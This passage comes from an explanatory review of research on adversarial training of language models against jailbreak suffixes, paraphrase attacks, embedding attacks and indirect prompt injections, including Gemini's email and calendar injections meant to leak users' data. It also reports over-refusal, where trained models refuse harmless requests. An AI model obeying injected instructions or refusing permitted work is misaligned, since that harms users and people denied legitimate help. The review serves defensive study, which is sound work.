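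$$2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat y-y)^2\big] \;+\; 2\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)\Big(\frac{M}{N+M}\Big)^2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert A x_q\rVert^2$$

where $y$ is the right answer and $\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)$ is the total variance of an example's $d$ numbers. The first term is the ordinary prediction error. The second is a penalty on large values in $A$, and its strength depends on the share of the examples that the attacker controls. Adversarial training in this model is thus ordinary training plus a penalty on its weights.

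### Where the square root comes from

Fu and colleagues find the $A$ that minimizes this loss and show that training converges to it. They then bound the error of a model trained at suffix length $M_{\text{train}}$ and attacked at length $M_{\text{test}}$:

$$\text{error} \;\le\; O(d) + O\!\Big(\frac{d^2}{N}\Big) + O\!\Big(N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\Big)$$

The attack lengths appear only in the last term. The damage an attacker can do grows with $M_{\text{test}}^2$. When the penalty is strong, it shrinks $A$ in proportion to $1/M_{\text{train}}^2$, and the error depends on the square of $A$, which gives $M_{\text{train}}^4$ in the denominator. The fraction can be rewritten as

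$$\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4} = \left(\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}\right)^{4}$$

so the bound stays the same as long as the training length grows with the square root of the test length. Against a suffix of 120 tokens, the ratio $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ is $10.95/5 = 2.19$ for training at length 5 and $10.95/20 = 0.55$ for training at length 20. Because of the fourth power, the last term is 256 times smaller at length 20.

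### How much the bound guarantees

A small example shows what the training does. Suppose each $x_i$ has ten independent features with variance 1, the prompt has 100 clean examples, and $\varepsilon=\sqrt{10}$, about the length of a typical example. The best $A$ then simply multiplies by a number $a$, and on clean prompts the model's prediction is on average $a$ times the right answer:

$$a = \frac{1}{1+\frac{11}{100+M_{\text{train}}}+100\Big(\frac{M_{\text{train}}}{100+M_{\text{train}}}\Big)^2}$$

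These results are for a test suffix of 120 examples and use the paper's bound before it is simplified to orders of magnitude. Error here means half the squared error, averaged over prompts.

| Training length | Average prediction as a share of the right answer | Bound on the error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 90% | 520 |
| 5 | 75% | 367 |
| 20 | 26% | 61 |
| 50 | 8% | 24 |

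The bound falls quickly, but the predictions also shrink towards zero, because the model becomes robust by relying less on its examples. Xing and colleagues' regression models similarly shrank towards predicting zero when the attack budget was large. A model that always answered zero would ignore its examples, so no suffix could affect it, and its error in this example would be 5. The bound can never fall below 20 here. In general, it is at least four times the error of always answering zero, so the theorem doesn't show that the trained model is any better than that.

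Refusing every request would be a language model's equivalent of always answering zero. The training data includes ordinary instructions to prevent this, but the theory has no separate term for them.

The square root also depends on how the prompt length $N$ behaves. The bound assumes that neither suffix is longer than some constant multiple of $N$. If $N$ stays fixed, the test suffix can therefore grow only so far. If $N$ grows along with the test suffix, the factor $N^2$ makes the last term at least of order

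$$\left(\frac{M_{\text{test}}}{M_{\text{train}}}\right)^{4}$$

and the square root is gone. To keep this term from growing, the training length would have to grow in direct proportion to the test length. The square-root rule therefore applies to prompts of a fixed length, followed by suffixes that aren't too much longer than the prompt.

A one-sentence harmful request might be about 20 tokens long, and some of the test suffixes were 120 tokens long. At these lengths, the simplified bound probably exaggerates how much harm extra tokens do. The exact bound depends on the attacker's share of the examples, $M_{\text{test}}/(N+M_{\text{test}})$, which can't exceed 1. With $N=20$, lengthening the suffix from 20 to 120 tokens raises the square of this share about threefold, while $M_{\text{test}}^2$ rises 36-fold.

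The theory gives a reason to expect that training on short suffixes will help against longer ones, but experiments are needed to determine whether it helps enough on a real model.

### Tests on real models

Fu and colleagues used five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Vicuna-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B). They trained a separate copy of each model at each suffix length of 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 tokens, then attacked every copy with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. For each of 100 harmful requests, they sampled ten replies and counted the attack as successful if an automated judge flagged any of the ten as harmful.

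Training at length 20 reduced the attack success rate by at least 30% in every setting, including suffixes of 120 tokens. In many settings the reduction was much larger. They also tested a bigger model, Vicuna-13B, at two training lengths. These are GCG's success rates against it, in percent:

| Training length | Test 5 | Test 10 | Test 20 | Test 40 | Test 60 | Test 80 | Test 100 | Test 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
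| No adversarial training | 92 | 94 | 99 | 96 | 98 | 96 | 99 | 98 |
| 5 | 11 | 19 | 30 | 53 | 55 | 67 | 70 | 68 |
| 20 | 12 | 9 | 11 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

Training on suffixes of length 5 protects well against suffixes of that length but poorly against long ones. Against suffixes of length 20, it achieves 78% of the reduction in attack success that training at length 20 achieves. Against suffixes of length 120, it lowers attack success by 30 percentage points, compared with 91 for training at length 20.

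Training on attack strings of length 20 also protected the model against strings of length 120. Nobody trained this model at length 120, but doing so could have removed at most the remaining 7 points of attack success, so training at length 20 retained at least 93% of the benefit against this attacker.

The long-suffix attacker may not have been close to the strongest possible one, though. GCG replaces at most one token per step, so 500 steps allow up to 100 replacements per token in a 5-token suffix but only about four in a 120-token suffix. The long-suffix attacker therefore searched a far larger set of strings much less thoroughly. It still did better than the short-suffix attacker against the model trained on 5-token suffixes, so the extra length helped. More steps at length 120 might have raised its success rate against the model trained on 20-token suffixes.

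Some models trained on longer suffixes were more vulnerable to short suffixes than to long ones. When Llama-3-8B was trained on 30-token suffixes, GCG broke it on 11% of requests with 5-token suffixes and on 1% with 120-token suffixes. These rates are rough because only 100 requests were tested, but the difference is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of requests alone. The inequality for nested attackers doesn't rule this out, because an attacker that always uses exactly 30 tokens cannot produce a 5-token suffix. Schott and colleagues' running robots had a similar problem with changes much smaller than those in training. A developer could avoid this by varying the suffix length during training.

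### Is it really the square root?

To test the theory, Fu and colleagues calculated the correlation between attack success and $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$. A correlation of 1 would mean that success rises in a straight line with the ratio. When GCG was both the training and the test attack, the correlation was above 0.7 for all five models, including 0.76 for Llama-3-8B and 0.87 for Qwen2.5-7B.

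The p-values for these correlations are tiny, as low as about $10^{-16}$, but they are calculated as if the 48 results per model were independent. The results come from only six trained copies of each model, each attacked at eight lengths. If one copy happened to train badly, all eight of its results would be worse.

A high correlation also doesn't establish the square root. Success should be higher when the test suffix is longer and lower when the training suffix is longer, so many formulas that combine the two lengths in this way will fit fairly well. The Vicuna-13B results make it possible to compare some of them, using the 16 success rates for the two trained copies:

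| Quantity | Correlation with attack success |
|---|---|
| $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ | 0.97 |
| $\ln(M_{\text{test}})/M_{\text{train}}$ | 0.97 |
| $M_{\text{test}}/M_{\text{train}}$ | 0.90 |
| $1/M_{\text{train}}$ | 0.78 |

The plain ratio $M_{\text{test}}/M_{\text{train}}$ predicts GCG's success rate less well than the square-root ratio, and individual entries confirm that it does not determine the rate by itself. The plain ratio is 4 both for training at length 5 and testing at 20 and for training at 20 and testing at 80, yet GCG succeeded 30% of the time in the first case and 6% in the second. The square-root ratio is 0.45 both for training and testing at 5 and for training at 20 and testing at 80, and the success rates are 11% and 6%, close enough that the difference could be chance.

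But a logarithm fits just as well as a square root, and the two give very different predictions for long attacks. For a model trained at 20 tokens and attacked with a 10,000-token suffix, the square-root ratio is 5, far above the 2.19 at which GCG succeeded 68% of the time. The logarithmic ratio is 0.46, the same as for training at 5 and testing at 10, where GCG succeeded 19% of the time. Neither extrapolation is reliable, but it matters which formula is right because attackers do use prompts far longer than 120 tokens, for instance by filling them with many examples of harmful answers.

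Most of the correlation also comes from the copy trained at length 5. For the copy trained at length 20, attack success doesn't rise with test length. The experiments are good evidence that training on somewhat longer suffixes protects against much longer test suffixes, but they only weakly support the particular rate.

### Other attacks

Developers cannot count on an attacker using GCG, so Fu and colleagues also tested the GCG-trained models with four other ways of making suffixes. These are the correlations between the square-root ratio and attack success for two of the models:

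| Test attack | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| BEAST | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| GCQ | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| AmpleGCG | −0.07 | −0.24 |
| AutoDAN | −0.12 | 0.16 |

A low correlation can mean that an attack almost always failed or that its success depended little on length. AmpleGCG and AutoDAN almost never succeeded against most of the trained models, whatever the training length, so there was hardly any variation for the ratio to explain. AmpleGCG is also a weak test because it uses a ready-made suffix generator that does not adapt to the defended model. BEAST, which builds a suffix token by token, succeeded more often. Against Llama-3-8B trained at length 20, it succeeded on 15% of requests at a test length of 120, compared with 1% for GCG. Training on GCG suffixes therefore protected less well against BEAST than against GCG, and length explained little of BEAST's success.

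The choice of training attack may matter. When Fu and colleagues used BEAST to train Vicuna-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, the correlations under GCG were 0.91 and 0.88. Training on attack strings of length 30 reduced attack success from nearly 100% to around 20% under both BEAST and GCG in every case they tested.

They also tried two attacks that don't add a suffix. DeepInception puts the request inside a fixed, hand-written role-play. PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request, read the reply and try again, for up to ten rounds. These are their success rates in percent:

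| Attack and model | No adversarial training | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception, Vicuna-7B | 76 | 39 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepInception, Qwen2.5-7B | 89 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PAIR, Vicuna-7B | 84 | 53 | 48 | 42 | 50 | 44 | 55 |
| PAIR, Qwen2.5-7B | 71 | 20 | 17 | 25 | 19 | 24 | 26 |

Training on gibberish suffixes gave some protection even against PAIR, which writes ordinary sentences. Training on 5-token suffixes gave most of that protection, and longer suffixes added no clear benefit. PAIR's success rate on Vicuna-7B stayed between 42% and 55%, which is about as much variation as chance would produce with 100 requests.

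This makes sense if the models learned both a general readiness to refuse harmful requests in unusual wording and a resistance to long strings of disruptive tokens. A few short suffixes are enough for them to learn the first. The second depends on suffix length and doesn't help against PAIR. Fu and colleagues suggest only that suffix attacks and other attacks may work by different mechanisms. Their experiments don't cover strings inserted elsewhere in the prompt.

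DeepInception's drop to zero is less impressive than it looks, because its prompt never changes.

### What short training saves

Training took 18 to 20 hours at length 50, 12 to 14 at length 20 and 9 to 10 at length 5, so shorter strings saved a modest amount of time. For Vicuna-7B, each extra token added roughly a quarter of an hour to a base of about nine hours. If that trend continued, training at length 120 would take about 36 hours, compared with 14 at length 20. Memory might be a bigger obstacle, but on time alone, training the missing matched models would have been feasible for at least one of the five.

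Adversarial training made the models' ordinary answers somewhat worse. Fu and colleagues had Llama-3-70B compare them with answers from Davinci003, an older OpenAI model, and the trained models won about half of the comparisons or more. These win rates show that the trained models didn't refuse everything, but Davinci003 is easy to beat, so the test could miss a moderate loss of quality.

Training on short attack strings also compares well with circuit breakers, a defence that trains a model to disrupt its internal processing when it starts to produce something harmful. On Mistral-7B, GCG succeeded on 20% to 28% of requests against circuit breakers, depending on suffix length, and on 6% to 11% against training on suffixes of length 20. On Llama-3-8B, the two defences did about equally well.

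### Later work

No other research group seems to have replicated these experiments. Two of the original researchers, Fu and Wang, extended the theory in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) to training in which the attacker changes embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, instead of the tokens themselves. Adjusting embeddings with PGD takes far less computation than searching for tokens.

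They add an embedding step to the same linear transformer and prove that the bound on its error under a suffix attack falls as the training attacker's radius grows. The bound also depends on how much the embedding step stretches its inputs in different directions, and it is best when no direction is stretched very much or very little. Adding a penalty for uneven stretching when training six real models gave them a better balance between usefulness and resistance to jailbreaks. This is some evidence that studying the simplified transformer can lead to useful ideas, but it doesn't test how training length should grow with attack length.

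*Bigger Is Safer* (2026) uses related theory to predict that the largest disturbance a model can withstand grows with the square root of its capacity. Among 21 pretrained language models, those that could learn a task from examples in the prompt tended to withstand larger disturbances when they had more capacity. The others showed almost no robustness at any size. This result concerns model size, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the square-root rule for suffix length.

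## Language models trained with less compute or a different attack method

An attacker can strengthen a suffix attack without lengthening the suffix by searching for more steps, switching to a better search method or putting the string somewhere else in the prompt. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) tests each of these changes on models of many sizes and measures how much compute the attacker and the defender need.

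### Classifiers of many sizes

They used ten Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. For most experiments, they turned the models into classifiers by replacing the layer that predicts the next token with one that chooses between two labels. The six classification tasks are detecting spam, recognizing positive film reviews, picking the more helpful of two conversations, picking the more harmless of two conversations, checking whether two passwords match, and deciding which of two words is longer. Even the smallest models do well on most of these tasks, and nobody has to judge free-text answers. A seventh task tests whether Qwen2.5 chat models refuse harmful requests, but they adversarially trained only the classifiers.

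All three attacks add a string to the end of the prompt. The simplest tries random ten-token strings until the model makes a mistake or the budget runs out. GCG adds ten tokens and BEAST adds 25. The attack success rate counts only examples that the model classified correctly before the attack.

Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time, but on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters did worse than one with 124 million.

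The training loop works like this:

1. Attack 200 clean training examples, using the current model, and add the results to a pool.
2. Put together 1,000 examples, up to 800 of them from the pool and the rest from the 20,000 clean ones. Favour attacked examples that are recent or that the model handles badly.
3. Train the model on these examples and save a copy.
4. Repeat with a longer search. For GCG, the search grows from 8 steps to 64 over the run.

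The largest Pythia model went through 5 rounds of adversarial training and the smallest through 60, which kept the total compute similar. On several tasks, 5 rounds reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and more rounds brought it below 5% at every model size. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more compute to reach a given level of robustness.

### How far the protection carried over

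Howe and colleagues first doubled the test attacker's search to 128 GCG steps. The protection held at every model size, although the increase was fairly small.

Training on GCG also protected models of every size against BEAST, and the protection kept growing during training. This is a mild test, because Howe and colleagues consider BEAST the weaker attack and ran it at lower settings than its inventors used.

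Protection carried over much less well from a weak attack method to a strong one. Training on random tokens reduced GCG's success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75%. Training on GCG brings it below 5%, so random tokens gave only about a fifth of that benefit. Large models gained even less. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models spot attacks by simple signs, such as unexpected text at the end of a prompt, and can learn these from random strings, while large models need more sophisticated examples to improve. They did not test this.

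In another test, GCG placed the adversarial string 90% of the way through the text instead of at the end. The larger models kept most of their protection, but smaller models improved more slowly during training or stopped improving. The smallest Qwen2.5 model's protection carried over when it was detecting spam but not when it was choosing the more harmless conversation.

No model was reliably protected against a string at the start of the prompt, though this test used only one random seed because it needed a lot of compute. One possible reason is that these models process text from left to right. A suffix can't change how the model has already processed the email before it, but a string at the start can affect how the model processes every word that follows. Training on suffixes doesn't expose the model to that effect. The length study may have the same limit, since even its longest test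 strings came at the end.

### Attack compute against defence compute

Howe and colleagues also plotted the compute an attacker needs against the compute the defender has spent on adversarial training. They fixed the attack success rate at 2%, so each line shows how much more an attacker must spend to keep succeeding that often. Both axes are logarithmic, and a straight line on such a plot corresponds to

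$$A = kD^{s}$$

where $D$ is the defender's compute, $A$ is the attacker's compute per input, $s$ is the slope of the line and $k$ sets its height. At a slope of 1, the success rate stays at 2% when both sides double their compute. The slope was below 1 for every model size they studied, which favours the attacker.

With a slope of 0.5, for example, if the defender doubles its compute, the attacker needs only $2^{0.5} \approx 1.41$ times as much as before to keep its success rate at 2%. An attacker that also doubles its compute will succeed more often than that. After ten doublings, the defender has used 1,024 times as much compute, and the attacker can keep up with 32 times as much. Adversarial training still increases the compute an attack needs, but each improvement takes more and more of the defender's compute. The slope was even less favourable to the defender when the test attacker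 moved the string.

Larger models might still favour defence, because their lines lie further up and to the left on the plot. Suppose a larger model has the same slope but four times the $k$. At the same defence compute, the attacker needs four times as much compute. The smaller model would need 16 times as much defence compute to get the same effect. If the lines keep moving this way as models grow, attacking a single input will eventually take more compute than all the adversarial training.

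This forecast extends a trend from fairly small classifiers, and the defence compute doesn't include the compute needed to build a larger model. A 2% success rate may also be enough for an attacker, since a spammer who can send 50 different emails would expect about one to get through. However, the attacker has to spend compute on every input, while the defender trains only once.

Howe and colleagues note that GCG is an inefficient way to produce training attacks and that a cheaper training attacker might shift the balance.

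### Attacks that are not text

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, proposed such an attacker. It changes the embeddings of a harmful request instead of its tokens, and is the kind of attacker that Fu and Wang later analysed. If $E(x)$ is the list of embeddings for request $x$, the attacker adds a small change $\delta_i$ to each one, with $\lVert\delta_i\rVert \le \varepsilon$, and uses ten gradient steps to make a harmful answer as likely as possible. The developer then adjusts the model to lower

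$$-\log p_\theta(\text{refusal}\mid E(x)+\delta) + \log p_\theta(\text{harmful answer}\mid E(x)+\delta)$$

The first term makes a refusal more likely, and the second makes the harmful answer less likely. The training data includes seven ordinary conversations for every harmful request, the same ratio as in the length study.

This attacker is stronger than a text attacker in that it can create inputs no sequence of words could produce. But it can't add tokens or rephrase the request, and $\varepsilon$ is only 5% to 30% of the size of a typical embedding, which is usually too small to turn one word into another. Neither attacker can make all of the other's changes, so the inequality for nested attackers gives no guarantee in either direction.

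Each embedding-space attack takes 20 passes through the model, compared with 2,570 for R2D2, an earlier method that trains on GCG suffixes. These are the success rates of two text attacks, in percent, before and after embedding-space training. Xhonneux and colleagues used 40 harmful requests, so each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points.

| Model | GCG before | GCG after | PAIR before | PAIR after |
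|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 70 | 5 | 27.5 | 15 |
| Phi-3-mini | 25 | 5 | 40 | 40 |
| Mistral-7B | 87.5 | 17.5 | 90 | 77.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | 75 | 5 | 87.5 | 10 |
| Llama-2-7B | 42.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The protection carried over well to GCG's gibberish suffixes, but unevenly to PAIR's ordinary sentences. A second version of the training reduced the success rate of both attacks to zero on Phi-3-mini. This version compares the model's answers with those of the original model and needs no ordinary conversations.

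These gains depended on the attack. When Xhonneux and colleagues ran the same kind of fine-tuning without it, GCG's success rate changed by at most 2.5 points. On Gemma-2B, one large attack step worked about as well as ten small ones. This resembles the results of one-step training on images, though the researchers did not check for the sudden collapse seen there.

An attack that can change the embeddings without limit at test time also breaks every one of the trained models. This matters mainly for models whose parameters are public, because someone who can only type a prompt can't edit embeddings.

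Some of the models had also learned to react to how a request was phrased. The harmful requests in the training data are mostly commands, such as "Tell me" or "Give instructions". In informal chats, Xhonneux and colleagues found that their models and the R2D2 model refused even harmless requests phrased this way, but accepted the same requests when they began with "Could you please". Most of their models still did better than the original models on a set of politely worded harmful requests.

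### What later tests found

Fu and Wang retested embedding-space training on six models. It lowered PAIR's success rate and GCG's average success rate on all six. GCG's average fell from 74.6% to 7.4% on Mistral-7B, for example, and from 41.0% to 23.6% on Llama-2-7B. Training a 7-billion-parameter model took about 15 minutes, compared with at least nine hours for the same laboratory's earlier training on short suffixes.

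However, the trained models were often much less useful. Mistral-7B's win rate against Davinci003 fell from 91% to 16%, and Vicuna-7B's fell from 77% to 37%. Qwen2.5-7B's fell less, from 91% to 77%. Part of the apparent protection may therefore come from the models giving worse answers in general, including to harmful requests.

Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, tested more kinds of attack and counted how many harmful requests succeeded with at least one of them. They also proposed combining text attacks with embedding attacks during training. For half the batches, their training attacker rewords the harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, then changes the embeddings of the reworded version. For the rest, it attacks the plain request. The table gives results for Zephyr-7B, in percent. "Any" is the share of 40 harmful requests that succeeded in at least one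 of seven forms, including the plain request. The last column is the share of harmless requests that the model answered.

| Training attack | GCG | PAIR | Any | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 97.5 | 100 | 98.8 |
| GCG suffixes (R2D2) | 0 | 7.5 | 77.5 | 33.6 |
| Embeddings | 5 | 42.5 | 70 | 50.8 |
| Rewordings | 55 | 15 | 77.5 | 94.0 |
| Rewordings and embeddings, separately | 10 | 15 | 22.5 | 47.2 |
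| Rewordings with changed embeddings | 12.5 | 0 | 15 | 74.0 |
| The same, plus some GCG suffixes | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 56.4 |

If R2D2 is treated as the model trained against GCG itself, training against the embedding attack kept about 94% of the benefit against GCG. But both models failed on most requests when the attacker could choose among methods. Training against two attackers together worked far better than training against either one alone, even though the test included several attacks not used in training.

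The PAIR results reverse the order found by Xhonneux and colleagues, who reported a success rate of 10% against their Zephyr-7B model and at least 40% against R2D2. PAIR's strength depends on how the tester sets up the model that writes the attacks, so these two tests don't show which defence is better against it.

Mixing also worked on larger models. On Qwen2.5-32B, at least one attack succeeded on 82.5% of requests after embedding-space training and on 7.5% after mixed training. But the model with mixed training answered only 47% of harmless requests, compared with 99% for the original model.

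When Dékány and colleagues prepared all the attacks in advance on the original model instead of updating them during training, the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded roughly doubled on both models they tried. Adding GCG suffixes improved protection further but raised the training time for Zephyr-7B from about two hours to sixteen.

### Ordinary prompts that training had missed

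Even mixed training left a large gap. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, produced test prompts with a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage. Given a harmful answer, it generates prompts that could plausibly have come before it. The prompts are varied, and they often work on models other than the one the attacker had in mind. Hu and colleagues then trained models on 16 such prompts for each harmful behaviour, with and without an added embedding attack. These are the success rates against Llama-3-8B on 100 harmful requests, in percent:

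| Training attack | GCG | Random alterations | Generated prompts | Any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| Embeddings | 4 | 0 | 88 | 88 |
| Dékány and colleagues' mix, with GCG | 4 | 2 | 77 | 77 |
| Generated prompts | 20 | 88 | 23 | 88 |
| Generated prompts with changed embeddings | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 |

The last row can serve as matched training against generated prompts, because its training and test prompts come from the same method. Compared with that row, embedding-space training retained about 15% of the benefit and mixed training about 32%. On Qwen2.5-14B, the figures were 8% and 28%. A developer who had tested only with GCG and random alterations would have thought embedding-space training was nearly perfect.

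Hu and colleagues explain the gap by distinguishing two ways training can fall short. The attacker may fail to find the worst change to a given request, or the collection of requests may leave out whole ways of asking. Embedding attacks help with the first problem but do little about the second, because every attack starts close to a request already in the collection. The results fit this explanation. Training on generated prompts alone protected well against more such prompts, but random alterations still succeeded 88% of the time.

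Protection also depended on the strength of the attacks used in training. Models trained on the 16 most effective generated prompts per behaviour withstood 78% of the generated test prompts, compared with 39% for models trained on the 16 least effective. Models trained on just one effective prompt per behaviour withstood 46%, more than those trained on 16 weak ones.

The combined method's training attacker resembled the hardest test attacker, so the result provides little evidence about transfer to another kind of prompt. Even with that resemblance, at least one attack succeeded on 36% of requests.

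### Training the attacker and defender together

Another approach trains an attacker to write prompts as the defender improves. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), one model plays both roles. It rewrites a request as the attacker to make it harder to handle, then answers it as the defender without seeing the attacker's reasoning. A separate classifier judges the result, and the two roles receive opposite rewards. Half of the original requests are harmless, and the attacker is also rewarded when the defender refuses one of these, so the defender can't do well by refusing everything.

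Liu and colleagues prove that if this contest reaches an equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, the defender answers every prompt safely. The defender can earn a reward of zero by refusing, so its average reward at equilibrium can't be negative. If some prompt led to an unsafe answer, which has a negative reward, the attacker could do better by switching to that prompt, so the contest would not be at equilibrium.

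The theorem assumes an attacker that can find any such prompt and a judge that is always right. It also describes a simpler game, without the extra rewards used in training. In practice, an attacker may stop improving long before it finds every weakness, much as the Go attackers and defenders spent nine rounds on new versions of the same trick.

The experiments give some support to training both the attacker and the defender. On WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial prompts, attacks succeeded 74% of the time against the original Qwen2.5-14B, 51% after training on a fixed set of attacks and 27% after self-play. Both kinds of training made ordinary answers worse. When Liu and colleagues added examples of good conversation to prevent this, attacks succeeded 51% of the time after training on fixed attacks and 37% after self-play. With these examples included, the two methods had almost equal attack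 success rates on another set of jailbreaks, at about 10%.

An attacker trained against a frozen defender used one tactic in 86% of its attacks. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. This may explain much of the difference in protection, because training against only one tactic does little to teach a defender to resist others.

The trained models also faced attackers that adapt to their replies. PAIR's success rate on Qwen2.5-14B fell from 22% to 11%. X-Teaming, which plans an attack over several turns of conversation, still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%. Self-play had used a single prompt and reply per game, so the defender had no practice with longer conversations. Liu and colleagues don't report these tests for the model trained on fixed attacks, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from letting the attacker learn.

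*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) uses separate attacker and defender models instead of a single model, and drops the assumption that their goals are exactly opposed. An attacker rewarded simply for making the defender fail might provoke useless but harmless answers, while a developer would rather it looked for dangerous ones.

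## Tests by people and on deployed systems

Automated attacks usually follow a fixed procedure with a stated limit, such as 500 search steps or ten rounds of rewriting. A person trying to get past a safeguard can switch methods when one fails, combine several, write software to help, and keep trying for weeks. Tests by people and tests on products already in use are therefore the most similar to the attacks that a deployed model will face.

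These tests are weaker evidence about how much of a model's resistance comes from adversarial training. Companies rarely train a second copy of a product without adversarial training, let alone one closely matched in other respects, so the benefit that remains against a stronger attacker is usually unknown. New releases also change many things at once, and companies keep details of their defences and of successful attacks secret, often for good reason.

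The rules of a test also affect its results. People who can send several messages are harder to resist than people limited to one, because they can react to each reply and approach a forbidden request gradually.

### Redwood Research's injury classifier

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran an early test of this kind. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried to build a system that continues a story without ever introducing an injury to a character. One language model wrote the next sentence, and a classifier rejected it if an injury seemed at all likely. The system failed if the classifier let through a sentence that introduced an injury.

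They attacked the classifier in three ways and trained it on the results. First, contractors wrote examples by hand that the classifier got wrong. Next, GPT-3 paraphrased those examples. Finally, contractors used a search tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier and suggested replacements that would lower its estimate of injury.

The experiment had better controls than most tests of commercial systems. Ziegler and colleagues compared classifiers trained with and without each kind of attack, using the same number of examples for each. In the main test, they randomly assigned contractors to a classifier each day without telling them which one.

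Of 100,033 randomly sampled continuations, 2,447 (about 2.4%) contained an injury. The final classifier missed only two of these, or about 0.002% of all the samples, but the classifier without adversarial training also missed two. The low failure rate came from ordinary training and a very strict threshold, which rejected any continuation with more than about a 0.2% estimated chance of injury, including roughly a quarter of the harmless ones. The test was also too small to detect further progress, since halving the failure rate would have meant about one fewer miss.

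Adversarial training did make failures harder for people to find. These are the average times a contractor needed to find one, in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Attacker | No adversarial training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor without the tool | 20 (16–24) | 44 (31–67) |
| Contractor with the tool | 13 (12–14) | 26 (24–29) |

Critics pointed out that the effort had only about doubled, when they had hoped for an increase of many orders of magnitude. The search tool also cancelled most of the gain. A contractor using it needed 26 minutes against the trained classifier, compared with 20 minutes for an unaided contractor against the untrained one.

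Training against weaker attackers gave some protection against stronger ones. Attackers using the tool took longer to break classifiers trained only on handwritten failures and their paraphrases than to break the original classifier. The final classifier also avoided most of the failures found in earlier ones, and failures found in the final classifier usually occurred in the earlier ones too. So adversarial training seems to have removed old weaknesses without creating many new ones.

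In Redwood's later *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, Daniel Ziegler, writing as dmz (2022), said that the project had fallen well short of its aim and that the original announcement had been too positive. A colleague using the tool took only about 40 minutes to find a blatant failure, in which a character died violently and the classifier put the chance of injury at 0.10%. Most of the contractors' examples were borderline cases, so the classifier had been trained on few blatant ones.

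dmz also suspected that the classifier had learned to recognize the style of the contractors' attacks without becoming more robust to anything else. Many contractors had found a simple trick and used it repeatedly, and the team had updated the classifier only once while collecting attacks with the tool. More frequent updates might have defeated each trick sooner and forced the contractors to look for others. The classifier may also have been too small to learn from the examples it had. With an ordinary threshold of 50%, it passed more than 99% of held-out examples from the tool as harmless, although contractors had judged most of them injurious.

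### Old and new attacks on Gemini

Companies now train products against a different threat, indirect prompt injection. An attacker hides an instruction in something an AI agent reads for its user, such as an email, and hopes the agent will obey it. Google DeepMind's report *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives unusually detailed figures for a product in use.

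The training attacker first used three automated searches to find injections that would make Gemini 2.0 send a user's private information to the attacker. TAP and Actor-Critic produced injections in ordinary language, while Beam Search added random tokens. Another attack then used the successful injections as examples to generate thousands more. Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 on conversations that contained these injections, with answers that ignored the injection and did what the user had asked.

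The first test reused injections made for Gemini 2.0. They succeeded 92% of the time against that model and 18% against Gemini 2.5, even though the test involved five software functions that the adversarial training had left out. The team then reran the three searches directly against Gemini 2.5. The table shows the success rate, in percent, of the best injection from each search when the attacker wanted the user's passport number. The training had included attacks through the email function but not through the calendar.

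| Search | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8 | 53.6 | 100 | 94.6 |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2 | 40.8 | 96.8 | 59.6 |
| Beam Search | 74.8 | 4.2 | 98.6 | 0 |

Success rates were on average 47 percentage points lower against Gemini 2.5, but an attacker who could choose the best search still succeeded more than half the time through email and nearly every time through the calendar. According to the report, testing with only the old injections would have overstated the model's robustness. Adaptive attacks exposed the same problem in most of the dozen published defences mentioned earlier.

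The gap between old and new attacks may be somewhat smaller than the difference between these numbers. The 18% covers a large collection of injections, while the table gives only the best one from each search. The two tests also used different functions.

It isn't clear how far the protection carried over to new functions. TAP's success rate fell by 46 points for email but only 5 for the calendar, which suggests the protection carried over poorly. But the success rates of the other two searches fell more for the calendar than for email.

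Gemini 2.0 is also an imperfect control because Gemini 2.5 was more capable in general. The report suggests that this may have made Gemini 2.5 more vulnerable to attacks written in ordinary language. If so, the comparison understates how much adversarial training protected against those attacks.

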